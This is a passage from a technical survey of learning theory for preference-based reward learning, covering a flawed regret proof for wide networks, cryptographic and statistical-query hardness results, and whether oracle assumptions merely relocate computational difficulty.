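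The contradiction also arises without noise. Suppose each input appears only once, and an opponent has fixed its outcome in advance by flipping a coin. Deb and colleagues assume only that the mean outcome is some function of the input, and these fixed outcomes satisfy that assumption. Earlier outcomes contain no information about the next one, so every predictor's expected loss is again at least T/8.

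The same construction works for decisions. In each round, the learner chooses between two new options, one with a loss of 0 and the other with a loss of 1, and a coin flip decides which is which. Every learner chooses wrongly half the time on average, so its expected regret is T/2. If no two inputs are parallel, λ₀ is positive and the setup meets the stated conditions for the √(KT) bound, so the bound can't hold in every case that meets those conditions.

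#### Preference labels and logarithmic loss

The theorem for logarithmic loss doesn't cover ordinary preference labels, because it requires every outcome to lie between z and 1 − z for some z above 0, but a duel's outcome is 0 or 1. The theorem has this restriction because the logistic function reaches 0 or 1 only at an infinite score, so a network with bounded scores can't fit either outcome exactly.

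Recoding 0 as 0.1 and 1 as 0.9 could get around the restriction, but the coin-flip test still applies. On fair flips, the best prediction is one half, which gives a loss of 0.37 per round under the loss function that Deb and colleagues use. A network that fits the recoded labels exactly has zero loss, so the regret against it still grows in proportion to T.

### How the growth constant depends on width

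The conclusion is false in general, so at least one step of the proof must fail. The theorem requires a unique minimizer and a growth constant μ that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The preprint's Appendix C claims both for the perturbed loss, but the perturbation can't provide both.

Deb and colleagues prove that if the algorithm could average over every pattern of signs, the loss would curve upward in every direction, so the minimizer would be unique. But a network has many directions in which moving the weights barely changes the prediction. Moving a distance s from the minimizer in such a direction raises the loss by only about c²s²/(2√m), all of it from the penalty. The growth constant is therefore at most of order c²/√m.

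The log T term in the regret bound contains 1/μ, so it becomes at least of order √m·log T, where m is the network's width. The proof requires m to be at least of order T⁵, which makes the term at least of order T^2.5·log T. For 1,000 rounds, T^2.5 is about 32 million. Deb and colleagues warn that a standard argument from strong convexity would give a factor of √m, and they try to avoid it by proving a constant μ separately.

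That separate proof concerns the loss the algorithm uses, which is an average over 8 log m patterns. For this loss, μ can stay constant, but the minimizer is no longer unique. Each pattern adds upward curvature to the loss in only one direction. At a width of one million, there are 111 patterns, so they add upward curvature in at most 111 directions, while the network has more than a million weights. In all other directions, the only curvature comes from the network itself, and it can be zero or negative.

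Deb and colleagues claim strong convexity for this loss, but their proof shows only that any single direction, fixed in advance, probably has enough curvature. With so few patterns, no proof could extend this result to all directions at once.

| Loss on one outcome | Unique minimizer? | Growth constant as width m increases |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | No | Does not shrink |
| Average over 8 log m sign patterns | No | Does not shrink |
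| Average over all sign patterns | Yes | Shrinks like 1/√m |

The interpolation step seems to have a scaling problem too. Its proof keeps the output layer fixed and moves only the hidden layers, by a distance of order √T/λ₀. By the paper's gradient bound, the output changes by at most order 1/√m for each unit of distance these weights move. At the width the regret proof requires, the total change in any prediction is at most of order 1/T², far too little to fit outcomes of 0 and 1. If the ball contains no interpolating network, the T/8 lower bound on regret doesn't apply, but the claim that the best network's loss is zero is also unsupported. Either way, the coin-flip test rules out a total loss of order log T.

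### Comparing only with networks of bounded norm

A usable guarantee needs a comparison class that contains f* but can't fit the noise. Chen and colleagues' theorem for two-layer networks allows this. It compares gradient descent with functions whose norm is at most D, where the norm measures how far the weights of an extremely wide network must move to represent the function. For inputs with p features, and treating C and L as constants, the regret is of order

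D√T + √p·D²·T/√m,

ignoring logarithms. D stays fixed as the network gets wider, so more width reduces the approximation error without letting the comparator fit more noise. An average regret of 0.01 needs a width and a number of rounds that are both of order 10,000, times factors that depend on D and p.

Suppose the gradients of the score at T different inputs all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. To give these inputs random scores of +1 and −1, the weights of a nearly linear network must move a distance of √T. Setting R = √T and C = L = 1 makes the first term of the regret bound 3T, so the theorem gives no guarantee relative to a network that fits coin flips. The true score function for the coin flips is zero everywhere, which requires no movement of the weights.

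Bounding the norm doesn't make every preference function learnable. If the gradients for different inputs are at right angles, a network with R = 10 can give a million inputs scores of only about 0.01 on average, because the squares of the scores can't sum to more than 100. The network can make useful predictions only if inputs share structure, so that one change to the weights moves many scores in the right direction. The learner also has to choose R in advance. If R is too small, the ball may exclude f* and leave an error that never shrinks, while a needlessly large R weakens the bound.

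This rate can be achieved without training a network. Foster and Rakhlin note that gradient descent works directly with a kernel, which corresponds to using the fixed features of an infinitely wide network. Its prediction regret against functions of bounded norm is of order √T, which gives SquareCB decision regret of order T^(3/4) for a fixed number of options. Unlike the bounds based on effective dimension, this result requires no assumptions about the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

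#### What unlimited computation would allow

The results of Chen and colleagues apply to networks that stay close to their initial weights. For larger classes, Foster and Rakhlin give the rate achievable with unlimited computing time. The rate depends on the class's metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within ε. If the entropy grows like ε^(−q), the best possible decision regret grows like T^((1+q)/(2+q)), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of options.

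They cite a result by Bartlett and colleagues that q = 2 for neural networks whose weight matrices have suitably bounded norms. The rate is then T^(3/4) again, but this class includes networks whose features change during training.

Like exponential weights on a large finite class, the algorithm that achieves this rate is impractical. With ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, it would have to track e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) functions.

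Foster and Rakhlin describe T^(3/4) as optimal for these networks, but their lower bound applies to a slightly modified class with the same entropy. A bound on entropy alone therefore can't guarantee a faster rate, though a particular family of networks might allow one. Both the upper and lower bounds assume independent contexts and a separate function for each action.

If an opponent chooses the contexts, the relevant quantity is sequential entropy, which allows each input to depend on earlier outcomes. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari developed the theory of sequential measures like this one. Foster and Rakhlin cite a later theorem by Rakhlin and Sridharan, which shows that if sequential entropy grows like ε^(−q) with q at most 2, some algorithm has prediction regret of order T^(q/(2+q)), or √T at q = 2. The theorem bounds the regret achievable in principle but does not give an efficient algorithm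 for networks.

Gradient descent on a wide network achieves √T regret in the nearly linear case. More computation cannot generally improve the resulting T^(3/4) rate for decisions, which Abe and colleagues proved optimal for linear functions with many features, according to Foster and Rakhlin. Unlimited computation does extend the guarantee to networks that learn new features, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Deb and colleagues prove that gradient descent achieves the same regret for those networks.

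## Hardness proofs and the targets that escape them

The regret bound for gradient descent on wide networks holds only while the network stays nearly linear. A better algorithm or proof might extend it to more networks, but probably not to all of them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient oracle exists even for the class of all reward networks with one hidden layer of moderate width. An oracle is efficient here if its running time grows at most polynomially with d, the number of inputs.

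Unlike the NP-hardness results for proper learning, these proofs also cover improper learners.

### A hidden subset that averages don't reveal

*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) limits the learner to statistical queries. The learner chooses a function h(x, y) of an input and its label, and a tolerance τ. It receives the average of h over the data distribution, with an error of up to τ. Averaging over a batch of b examples gives an error of about 1/√b, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to a batch of about a million. Each entry of a gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with large batches is a statistical query algorithm that makes one query per weight per step.

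The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is a network built around a secret subset S of k inputs. It has m = 2^k hidden units, one for each pattern w of k signs:

g_S(x) = Σ_w χ(w)·φ(w·x_S/√k).

Here x_S is the list of inputs in S, χ(w) is the product of the signs in w, and φ is either a sigmoid or a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Flipping the sign of one input in S flips the sign of g_S, while inputs outside S have no effect. For any two different subsets of size k, some input belongs to only one of them, and flipping its sign flips the sign of the product of the two networks. That product therefore averages to zero, so the candidate networks are orthogonal.

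A single query can correlate strongly with only a few of many orthogonal candidates. If the query and the candidates all have norm at most 1, the squared correlations between the query and the candidates sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² candidates can have a correlation above τ in magnitude. If the learner receives the answer it would get from random labels, it can rule out only those candidates.

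With 1,000 inputs and k = 20, the target has about a million hidden units and there are 3 × 10⁴¹ possible subsets. Even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which takes a batch of a trillion examples, each query rules out at most 10¹² subsets, so the learner needs about 3 × 10²⁹ queries. In general, the number of queries grows like d^(c·log m) for some constant c, faster than any polynomial once m grows with d.

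#### Exact labels and click-like labels

Goel and colleagues prove two versions of the hardness result. In the first, the label is the network's exact value, and the bound covers only queries that multiply the label by a function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared loss uses only queries of this kind. More general queries can be much more powerful, because an exact real number contains a lot of information. Goel and colleagues note that known statistical query algorithms beat the bound for the restricted queries on some orthogonal families of polynomials.

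In the second version the labels are 1 or −1 at random, and this loophole closes. For a given x, a query can take only two values, so

h(x, y) = ½[h(x, 1) + h(x, −1)] + ½y·[h(x, 1) − h(x, −1)].

The first term doesn't involve the label, and the second is the label times a function of the input, so no query is more powerful than the restricted kind. The theorem holds when the average label is ψ(g_S(x)), for any odd, increasing function ψ with values between −1 and 1.

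Bradley-Terry data has this form. When an option with reward r is compared with one with reward 0, the average outcome is 2σ(r) − 1 = tanh(r/2), an odd and increasing function of r. The bound therefore applies directly to clicks. It rules out large-batch gradient descent on any polynomial-size network with any efficiently computable loss, and it requires no unproven assumption.

In a small experiment, Goel and colleagues used 14 inputs and a target with 128 hidden units, so S contained 7 inputs. They trained a network with 640 hidden units and 10,241 weights on 6,000 examples with random labels of this kind. Training error came close to zero, but test error stayed high. There are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 inputs out of 14, so a program could have tried every subset.

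One weakness of the theorem is that its targets may become very small, because the proven lower bound on their typical size falls exponentially with k. The theorem therefore rules out only learners that detect a faint signal. An oracle whose error stayed at a small constant would not contradict it.

### Results for every efficient algorithm

Statistical query bounds don't cover algorithms that use examples individually. Suppose the label records whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of the bits is even or odd. Averages give almost no information about the subset, but each exact label gives a linear equation modulo 2, and solving these equations quickly identifies the subset. To rule out every efficient algorithm, a proof has to assume that some other problem is hard.

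Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, use a problem called Learning with Rounding. (They are a different group from the one that proved the regret bound for wide networks.) The problem is to find a secret list of integers between 0 and q − 1 from labeled examples. Each example is a random list of the same kind, and its label is the inner product of the two lists modulo q, rounded to one of p evenly spaced levels. Without the rounding, linear algebra would find the secret. Cryptographers conjecture that even telling the rounded labels from random ones is as hard as the worst cases of certain lattice problems, and several proposed encryption schemes depend on this being hard.

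To turn this into a problem about networks, Chen and colleagues divide the real line into q intervals, each equally likely to contain a Gaussian number, so that each Gaussian input represents an integer. A ReLU network can't jump at the boundaries between intervals, which would make the conversion unreliable there. Chen and colleagues therefore add units that push the output to zero near almost every boundary. The resulting target has two hidden layers, polynomial size and values between 0 and 1. An efficient algorithm that learned all such targets to a squared error of one over a polynomial in d would break Learning with Rounding in slightly more than polynomial time.

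The same paper proves an unconditional bound for all statistical query algorithms with exact labels. This was surprising because Vempala and Wilmes (2019), *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, had observed that a few general queries are enough to learn any class whose members almost never take the same value. That observation does not apply to the networks that Chen and colleagues construct, which take the same value as each other on a sizeable share of inputs.

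#### One hidden layer

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn when a little Gaussian noise is added to the labels. Its targets depend on a single secret direction w in the input space. Along w, the target zigzags between −1/4 and 1/4, completing at least 2√d cycles per unit of distance.

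With 100 inputs that is 20 cycles, so two options 0.025 apart along the secret direction can be at a peak and a trough. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network can reproduce the zigzag exactly over any bounded range, and covering four standard deviations on either side takes 322 hidden units. The general theorem requires a width that grows faster than √(d log d).

Li and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm that did slightly better than always predicting the average would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for a lattice problem. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and the problem is to decide whether its shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or exceeds that length by a polynomial factor. Researchers widely believe this problem is hard even for quantum computers, and the security of lattice-based cryptography depends on its hardness.

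When labels are real numbers, hardness depends on the size of the noise. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) study the same kind of target, with a cosine in place of the zigzag, in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*. They prove that it is hard to learn when an opponent chooses small errors in the labels. But if the errors are smaller than roughly exp(−d³), a lattice algorithm finds the secret direction from d + 1 examples.

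#### Choosing the inputs

Chen and colleagues also let the learner request the target's value at any input. Even then, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can reach a squared error of 1/16 for all networks of a certain fixed depth. Six hidden layers are enough for this result under one of these assumptions, the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. A learner that can request these values can also simulate people's comparisons of any pair, so letting it choose which pairs people compare doesn't remove the difficulty either.

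| Result | Target network | Labels | Learners covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | One hidden layer | Exact | Statistical queries that multiply the label by a function of the input | None |
| Goel and colleagues | One hidden layer and a squashing output | Random, 1 or −1 | All statistical query algorithms | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Exact | All statistical query algorithms | None |
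| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Exact | All efficient algorithms | Learning with Rounding is hard |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer, width above order √(d log d) | Small Gaussian noise | All efficient algorithms | A lattice problem is hard for quantum computers |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed depth | Exact, at inputs the learner chooses | All efficient algorithms | Decisional Diffie-Hellman, or a lattice-based alternative |

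### From exact values to clicks

Most of these theorems concern learners that observe the target function's values, whereas a preference oracle observes only which option won each comparison. Hardness still carries over, because anyone with the values can simulate the comparison outcomes.

Suppose f takes values between 0 and 1, like the targets of Chen and colleagues, and a learner has examples (x_i, f(x_i)). For each example, the learner tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability σ(f(x_i)) and records heads as a win for x_i over a reference option with reward 0. These records are Bradley-Terry comparisons with true reward f, and realizability holds. If the reward class has no option with a known reward of 0, the learner can use one of the examples as the reference, since its value is given and can be added back later.

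The learner then gives these comparisons to an online regression oracle and averages the oracle's successive predictors, as in the section on oracle assumptions. The expected squared distance between their average ȳ and f* = 2σ(f) − 1 is at most Reg(T)/T.

The last step recovers the reward. The learner converts ȳ into a win probability (1 + ȳ)/2 and clips it to the range from σ(0) = 0.50 to σ(1) = 0.73. Clipping can only reduce the error, because the true probability lies in that range. Inverting the logistic function gives an estimate f̂, and because the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.197 on this range,

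E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] ≤ 6.5 × Reg(T)/T.

If Reg(T) were at most d√T, for instance, reaching a target error of 0.01 with d = 100 inputs would require about four billion simulated comparisons. This number grows only polynomially with d, so an efficient oracle with this regret for all two-hidden-layer reward networks would be an efficient learner of the kind that Chen and colleagues rule out.

This step requires the bound on rewards. If rewards could reach 10, the factor of 6.5 would become 120 million, and if they grew with d, the factor could grow exponentially.

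The simulated comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, so the argument also covers the other two oracles. An offline regression oracle returns a suitable predictor directly. For a maximum-likelihood oracle, the Hellinger bound from the section on imperfect oracles shows that the predictor is suitable, provided the network stores each weight with a limited number of bits, which makes log|F| at most 0.69 times the total number of bits.

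#### Clicks are harder than values

A more direct argument gives a stronger conclusion for the one-hidden-layer targets. Li and colleagues start from samples in which x is Gaussian and z is either the position within the zigzag's cycle, plus a little noise, or a random number unrelated to x. Their assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart.

Suppose we multiply the zigzag by 12, so that rewards run from −3 to 3, and toss a coin with win probability σ(reward at z). If z is unrelated to x, the results are fair coin flips that nobody can predict. Otherwise they are almost exactly the clicks of a reward network with one hidden layer. An efficient oracle that predicted these clicks noticeably better than chance would therefore distinguish the two cases. The noise in z doesn't prevent this, because the assumption holds even when the noise is small enough to leave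 any polynomial number of clicks practically unchanged.

For these rewards, always predicting 50% has a mean squared distance of 0.40 from f*. Someone who knew the secret direction could predict 79% of the clicks correctly. When d is large, an efficient algorithm can't predict noticeably more than 50% of them correctly with any polynomial number of comparisons. Its total squared error then grows like 0.40T, which is too large for the theorem about duels to be useful.

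This argument holds even if the reward itself has no noise. The lattice algorithm of Song and colleagues needs labels with exponentially small errors, but a click is one random bit. Estimating a reward to within error s takes on the order of 1/s² clicks on the same pair, so reaching the precision the algorithm needs would take exponentially many clicks.

### What the proofs leave open

Stochastic gradient descent with small batches responds to individual examples, so it is not a statistical query algorithm. According to Goel and colleagues, Abbe and Sandon (2020) showed that it can imitate any efficient learner. An unconditional lower bound for small-batch gradient descent would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

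*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that what gradient training can learn depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ of the gradients. With fine enough precision, training can simulate any method that learns from samples. If bρ² is much larger than log d, where d is the number of inputs, it can do no more than a statistical query algorithm. For 1,000 inputs and a precision of 0.01, that condition requires batches well above 69,000, so the bound of Goel and colleagues doesn't formally apply to a run with batches of 512 comparisons at that precision.

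This exception may not help much in practice. A training run can simulate an arbitrary learner only if it is set up to do so, and engineers don't build reward networks that way. Stochastic gradient descent is also an efficient algorithm at any batch size, so the cryptographic results still apply to it.

The more serious limitation is that the proofs describe the worst case. An oracle assumption requires success for every f* in F, so a few hard functions are enough to refute it. The hard functions in these proofs contain a secret chosen to be hard to find, and nothing suggests that people's preferences about answers contain one.

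Efficient algorithms also exist for restricted classes of networks. Li and colleagues list many that learn one-hidden-layer networks from Gaussian inputs, all with conditions on the weights, such as linearly independent weight vectors for the hidden units. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm for ReLU networks of any depth without bias terms. Its running time is polynomial in d but may grow very quickly with network size. A theorem for one of these classes could assume an oracle that exists, but these algorithms learn from values, so their guarantees would have to be proved again for clicks.

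### Frozen features and a linear head

The simplest restriction is to train only the last layer. The weights of a pretrained language model stay fixed, and its internal activations serve as features of an answer. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, computed by a layer called a linear head. The logistic loss is then convex in the trainable weights, so gradient descent is a proven online oracle.

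This works even with many features. Suppose there are 4,096 features, reward gaps stay below 2, and training uses a million comparisons. The bound of order d log T/κ² is then about five million, which is too large to be useful. But if the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most 10, the regret of gradient descent is of order 10√T regardless of the number of features, or about 0.01 per comparison, ignoring constants.

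The guarantee is relative to the best linear head, so it is useful only if some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. The hardness proofs imply that, whatever the features are, there are rewards that no weighted sum of them comes close to.

A counting argument shows how poorly a weighted sum of fixed features can fit the networks of Goel and colleagues. The networks are orthogonal, so if each is scaled to size 1, the shares of each that a weighted sum of D fixed features can reproduce, measured by squared size, add up to at most D. With 100 inputs and secret subsets of 7, there are 16 billion networks, so 4,096 features can reproduce at most 0.00003% of each network on average.

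So a frozen model can't be a good starting point for every possible reward. It helps only if its earlier training favoured features related to the rewards people actually have. Pretraining on human writing may well favour such features, but that is an empirical claim, and the convexity of the loss is not evidence for it.

Vempala and Wilmes fix a layer of random hidden units and train only the output weights, using gradient descent on the squared loss with inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. They show that with d inputs and about d^(ck) hidden units, for some constant c, the error comes close to that of the best polynomial of degree k. The network therefore needs far more units to fit interactions among many inputs than to fit simple trends. With 100 inputs, k = 3 and c = 1, the count is about a million.

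They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for several kinds of statistical query, so training the hidden layer as well wouldn't help much with the hardest polynomials of a given degree. In their setting, gradient descent learns the low-degree parts of a target much faster than the high-degree parts. Reward models differ from this setting in their pretrained features, loss and inputs, but the dependence on degree suggests why a list of generic features might work well for some rewards and badly for others.

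If training changes the pretrained layers too, the loss becomes nonconvex again and this guarantee no longer applies.

### Rewards that leave a trail

Some targets are easy for gradient descent even when it has to learn the features. In a single-index target, the reward depends on the input only through one unknown direction w, so r(x) = g(w·x). The zigzag is also a single-index target, so whether a target is easy depends on the shape of g as well as on this structure.

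For Gaussian inputs, one can write g as a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are orthogonal to each other. The information exponent is the lowest degree in that sum with a nonzero weight. It is 1 for g(z) = z and 3 for g(z) = z³ − 3z.

The information exponent, now written k, determines how strongly the gradient pulls towards w at the start of training. The pull is proportional to the overlap between the starting direction and w, raised to the power k − 1. With 10,000 inputs, a random starting direction has an overlap of about 0.01, so this factor is 1 for k = 1 and about 0.0001 for k = 3.

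Song and colleagues credit Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021) with the term and with sharp bounds on how many examples stochastic gradient descent needs. Ignoring logarithms, the number grows like d when the exponent is 1 and like d² when it is 3. In this case, d is 10,000 and d² is 100 million.

#### How clicks change the exponent

Those bounds assume that the learner observes rewards. With clicks, the relevant function is the average outcome, tanh(g/2), whose exponent can differ from that of g. In the earlier example, g(z) = z³ − 3z, the reward has zero correlation with z because small negative contributions at moderate values of z cancel large positive ones at extreme values. The logistic function flattens the extreme rewards, so the contributions no longer cancel. Numerical integration gives a correlation of about −0.25 between z and the outcome of a comparison against reward 0.

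The exponent for clicks is therefore 1. A learner could find the direction, up to sign, by multiplying each input by its outcome (1 or −1) and averaging the results. If the inputs have 10,000 dimensions, the signal in this average exceeds the noise after about 160,000 comparisons.

Flattening doesn't help with every reward. Suppose each answer has many independent properties, each coded 1 or −1, and the reward is the product x₁x₂x₃. Flipping any one of the three reverses the preference, so no single property or pair of properties correlates with the clicks. With 1,000 properties, there are 166 million triples to search. This is a small-scale version of the secret subset that Goel and colleagues use in their proof, which works for any odd squashing function.

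#### Staircases

Adding two simpler terms makes the reward x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and the clicks then have a correlation of 0.34 with each term. A network can learn x₁ first. Hidden units that respond to x₁ can then learn to respond to x₁x₂ by adding one property, and then to x₁x₂x₃ by adding another. Theorists call such a target a staircase.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved that stochastic gradient descent learns almost all targets of this type with a number of examples proportional to d. Their theorem covers two-layer networks in a large-width limit where the features change during training, unlike in the kernel regime. It uses the squared loss and observed target values, so a version for comparisons would need its own proof.

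There appears to be no published evidence that the reward functions behind human choices have a low information exponent or a staircase structure, though many plausibly do. People who compare two answers may care about correctness by itself and then about finer points that depend on it, which would give a network something easy to learn first. A preference that reversed whenever any one of 20 properties changed would be very strange.

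Counting clicks would not be enough to test this, because both concepts depend on how one describes the inputs. The theorems assume inputs made up of independent Gaussian numbers or independent properties, and text does not naturally break down into either. The same reward could be a single feature in one pretrained model and a complicated interaction among features in another.

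## Whether the oracle only moves the computational difficulty

The hardness proofs support an objection to theorems that assume an oracle. The running time of an oracle-efficient algorithm is

(number of oracle calls) × (time per call) + (all other work),

and the theorems bound only the number of calls and the other work. If the difficulty lies in the time per call, the word "efficient" describes only the easy part of the problem. MinMaxDB, for example, is oracle-efficient for a class of 2^1000 functions, although exponential weights would take about 2^1000 steps per call.

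The definition also doesn't limit how powerful an oracle may be. An oracle that returned the best answer to every prompt would make all of preference learning trivial. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) concede that theorists usually choose oracles ad hoc, and that almost every new algorithm for the problems in the paper uses a new set.

They still defend the use of oracles. Without one, a hardness proof for a decision problem often shows only that fitting is hard, although neural networks often succeed at fitting in practice. Assuming that fitting is easy isolates the remaining difficulty, which is mainly exploration. They compare this to cryptography, where researchers work out what follows from an assumption without knowing whether it is true.

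This defence is strongest for problems where every successful learner would have to solve the oracle's task anyway, and weakest for those where much of the difficulty remains outside the oracle.

### Duels cannot avoid regression

With ten options, each round of MinMaxDB requires computing ten reward scores and the 45 differences between them, and solving a small convex problem. For a reward network with a billion weights, computing the scores takes about 20 billion arithmetic operations, and solving the convex problem takes negligible computation in comparison. The objection is therefore correct that nearly all the computation is in the oracle.

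This would be a flaw in MinMaxDB if another duelling algorithm could do without regression. For general preference functions, none can. Suppose option a beats option b with an unknown probability p(x), and some learner has low decision regret on every problem of this kind. To estimate p(x), we can run many copies of the learner, each with its own threshold c between 0 and 1. When a copy asks for a duel between a and b, it receives the real outcome with probability one half. Otherwise it receives the result of a coin flip that a wins with probability 1 − c. The copy therefore sees a win for a with probability

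(p + 1 − c)/2,

which is above one half exactly when p is above c. Copies with thresholds below p should pick a, and the others should pick b. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, the average probability of picking a is an estimate of p.

A copy that picks the wrong option loses |p − c|, so the loss is small only if its threshold c is close to p. Suppose p is 0.69 and every copy with a threshold between 0.59 and 0.69 wrongly picks b. The estimate is then 0.59, and the copies' average regret is 0.005. In general, the squared error of the estimate is at most twice the average regret, apart from a small error due to the spacing of the thresholds.

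An efficient duelling algorithm whose average regret goes to zero therefore gives an efficient predictor whose average squared error also goes to zero. This is the weaker version of the online regression assumption, though with a slower rate. MinMaxDB provides the converse, so for a fixed number of options the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors. But the argument requires the learner to handle all the shifted preferences that the thresholds create. Golowich and colleagues give a similar equivalence for one-step problems with observed rewards.

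For duels, then, the objection is right that the computational difficulty is in the oracle. But the reduction does not create this difficulty, because any algorithm that learned to choose well would have to overcome it.

### A perfect offline solver is not an online oracle

The predictor in this argument works online, so it must do well on each new context as it arrives. Training a network on stored comparisons is closer to offline solving, which finds the best fit to existing data. Even a perfect offline solver can be of little help in making online predictions.

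*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studies a learner that follows one of N experts in each round. An opponent then makes a move, which determines every expert's loss. The learner can look up any expert's loss against any move, and can ask an oracle which expert does best against any given mixture of moves. Each oracle call takes constant time, apart from the time needed to write down the mixture.

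This can go wrong, for example, with a million numbered experts divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, where one randomly chosen expert in each block is good. In round t, the opponent names the good expert in block t. An expert's loss in that round is 0 if it is good and comes from block t or a later block, and 1 otherwise. The good expert in the last block therefore always has a loss of 0.

Before round t, the learner has seen the good experts from all the earlier blocks, and every one of them will have a loss of 1 in round t. If the learner queries the oracle for the best expert so far, the oracle can correctly return the good expert from block t − 1, which has had no losses yet. A learner that always follows the oracle's latest answer can therefore have a loss of 1 in all 1,000 rounds.

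The learner does better by searching. After the first round, it can test any expert by looking up that expert's loss against the opponent's first move. Only good experts have a loss of 0 against that move. If the learner tests the last block one expert at a time, it needs about 500 lookups on average to find a good expert, and it has no further losses after that. The number of lookups is of order √N, the size of a block. Hazan and Koren prove that no algorithm with an expected running time much below √N can guarantee an average regret under one half.

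They also give an algorithm that achieves low regret in time of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the oracle, the time is of order N. The oracle therefore helps, but much less than with independent data, where time of order log N is enough. For N = 2^1000 experts, log N is about 693 and √N is about 3 × 10^150.

A corollary covers losses that, like a network's, are nonconvex functions of d weights. The paper states that a learner needs time of order 2^(d/2), up to polynomial factors, to bring its average regret below one half, even if it can minimize any combination of past losses exactly. But the losses in the proof never exceed 1/√d, so the proof only supports a threshold of 1/(2√d). The time needed to get below that threshold is still exponential in the number of weights.

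#### Predictors outside the class

The learner in this setting has to follow one of the experts, so the lower bound covers proper learners. An online regression oracle may be improper, so the bound might not apply to an ensemble of networks, for example. However, Hazan and Koren cite a result by Blum (1990) that, under cryptographic assumptions, some class is efficiently learnable from independent examples but not online. Blum's online model counts only wrong predictions, so his result also covers predictors outside the class.

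In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) count oracle calls instead of running time. Their learner can make any yes-or-no predictions, but it has access to the function class only through the oracle. They prove that, even for very simple classes, if the learner makes Q calls over T rounds, with Q much smaller than √T, its regret can be forced up to order T/Q.

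With five calls over a million rounds, regret is therefore of order 200,000, ignoring constants. FALCON also needs only five fits over a million rounds, but it achieves nearly the best possible rate because its contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. The two settings differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests how much occasional retraining depends on contexts being drawn this way.

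Attias and colleagues also give an algorithm with regret of order √T over T rounds for simple classes of functions. Earlier methods ran a separate copy of a learner for every guess about the rounds in which it would make a mistake. The new algorithm drops each copy whose sequence of labels no function in the class fits exactly, and its oracle only decides whether such a function exists. It makes about T^(v+1) oracle calls, where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With v = 10 and 1,000 rounds, that is 10³³ calls. If the class is a network that can fit any labels exactly, every sequence passes the test and the algorithm drops no copies.

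#### Contexts that change within limits

Real contexts are rarely either independent draws from one distribution or choices made by an opponent. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, study a case in between. Each round, an opponent picks a distribution for the next context, but no context may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed base distribution. When σ = 1, the contexts are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0, the opponent can pick almost any distribution. Qin and Zhang's condition for offline oracles is similar, with A in place of 1/σ.

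If the base distribution contains equal numbers of cooking and tax questions, a week with only cooking questions corresponds to σ = 1/2. With unlimited computation, the best possible regret grows only like log(1/σ). For yes-or-no predictions, the regret of the oracle-efficient algorithms of Block and colleagues includes a factor of about √(1/σ), which is 1.4 in this example. If σ is 1/10,000, the factor is 100, while log(1/σ) is only 9. Block and colleagues also prove that every proper learner using an offline solver needs time of order at least √(1/σ), so a large part of this gap is unavoidable for proper learners.

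In a duel, the input also includes the two options, which the learner picks. With ten options there are 100 ordered pairs, so no pair can be more than 100 times as likely as under uniform choice. Smoothness therefore still holds when the learner chooses adaptively, with σ divided by 100. If the options are all possible texts, there are too many pairs for the condition to be useful.

One of these algorithms calls the offline solver once per round. Before the call, it adds made-up examples from the base distribution, each with a random positive or negative weight. This randomness makes the solver's answer change less from round to round, which makes it harder for the opponent to exploit. The algorithm must be able to sample from the base distribution, and Block and colleagues show that without this ability, regret can be at least T/2 for up to 1/σ rounds.

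The made-up examples also make the solver's task unlike ordinary training, because it has to find nearly the best fit to a mixture of real data and noise, some of it with negative weights. Rohatgi and Foster point out that an oracle that solves optimization problems on arbitrary data can be much stronger than one that only learns from independent data with a true function in the class. Engineers' experience with reward networks is mostly evidence about the weaker kind of oracle.

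So a network that fits stored comparisons well isn't automatically an online oracle, and no general method can efficiently turn it into one. A direct proof that uses the network's structure is still possible. The regret bound for gradient descent on wide networks is proved this way, without using an offline solver.

### When exploration is harder than prediction

In a duel, people supply a label that depends on the function the learner is estimating. In multi-step problems, the learner may have to find useful situations before it receives any informative label.

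Theorists often study this with block Markov decision processes. For example, a robot's camera can produce an enormous number of different images, but one of a few hidden states, such as which room the robot is in, fully describes its situation. Each image belongs to exactly one hidden state. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the robot's action, possibly with some randomness. The learner knows a class Φ of decoders, which are functions from images to hidden states, but not which decoder is correct.

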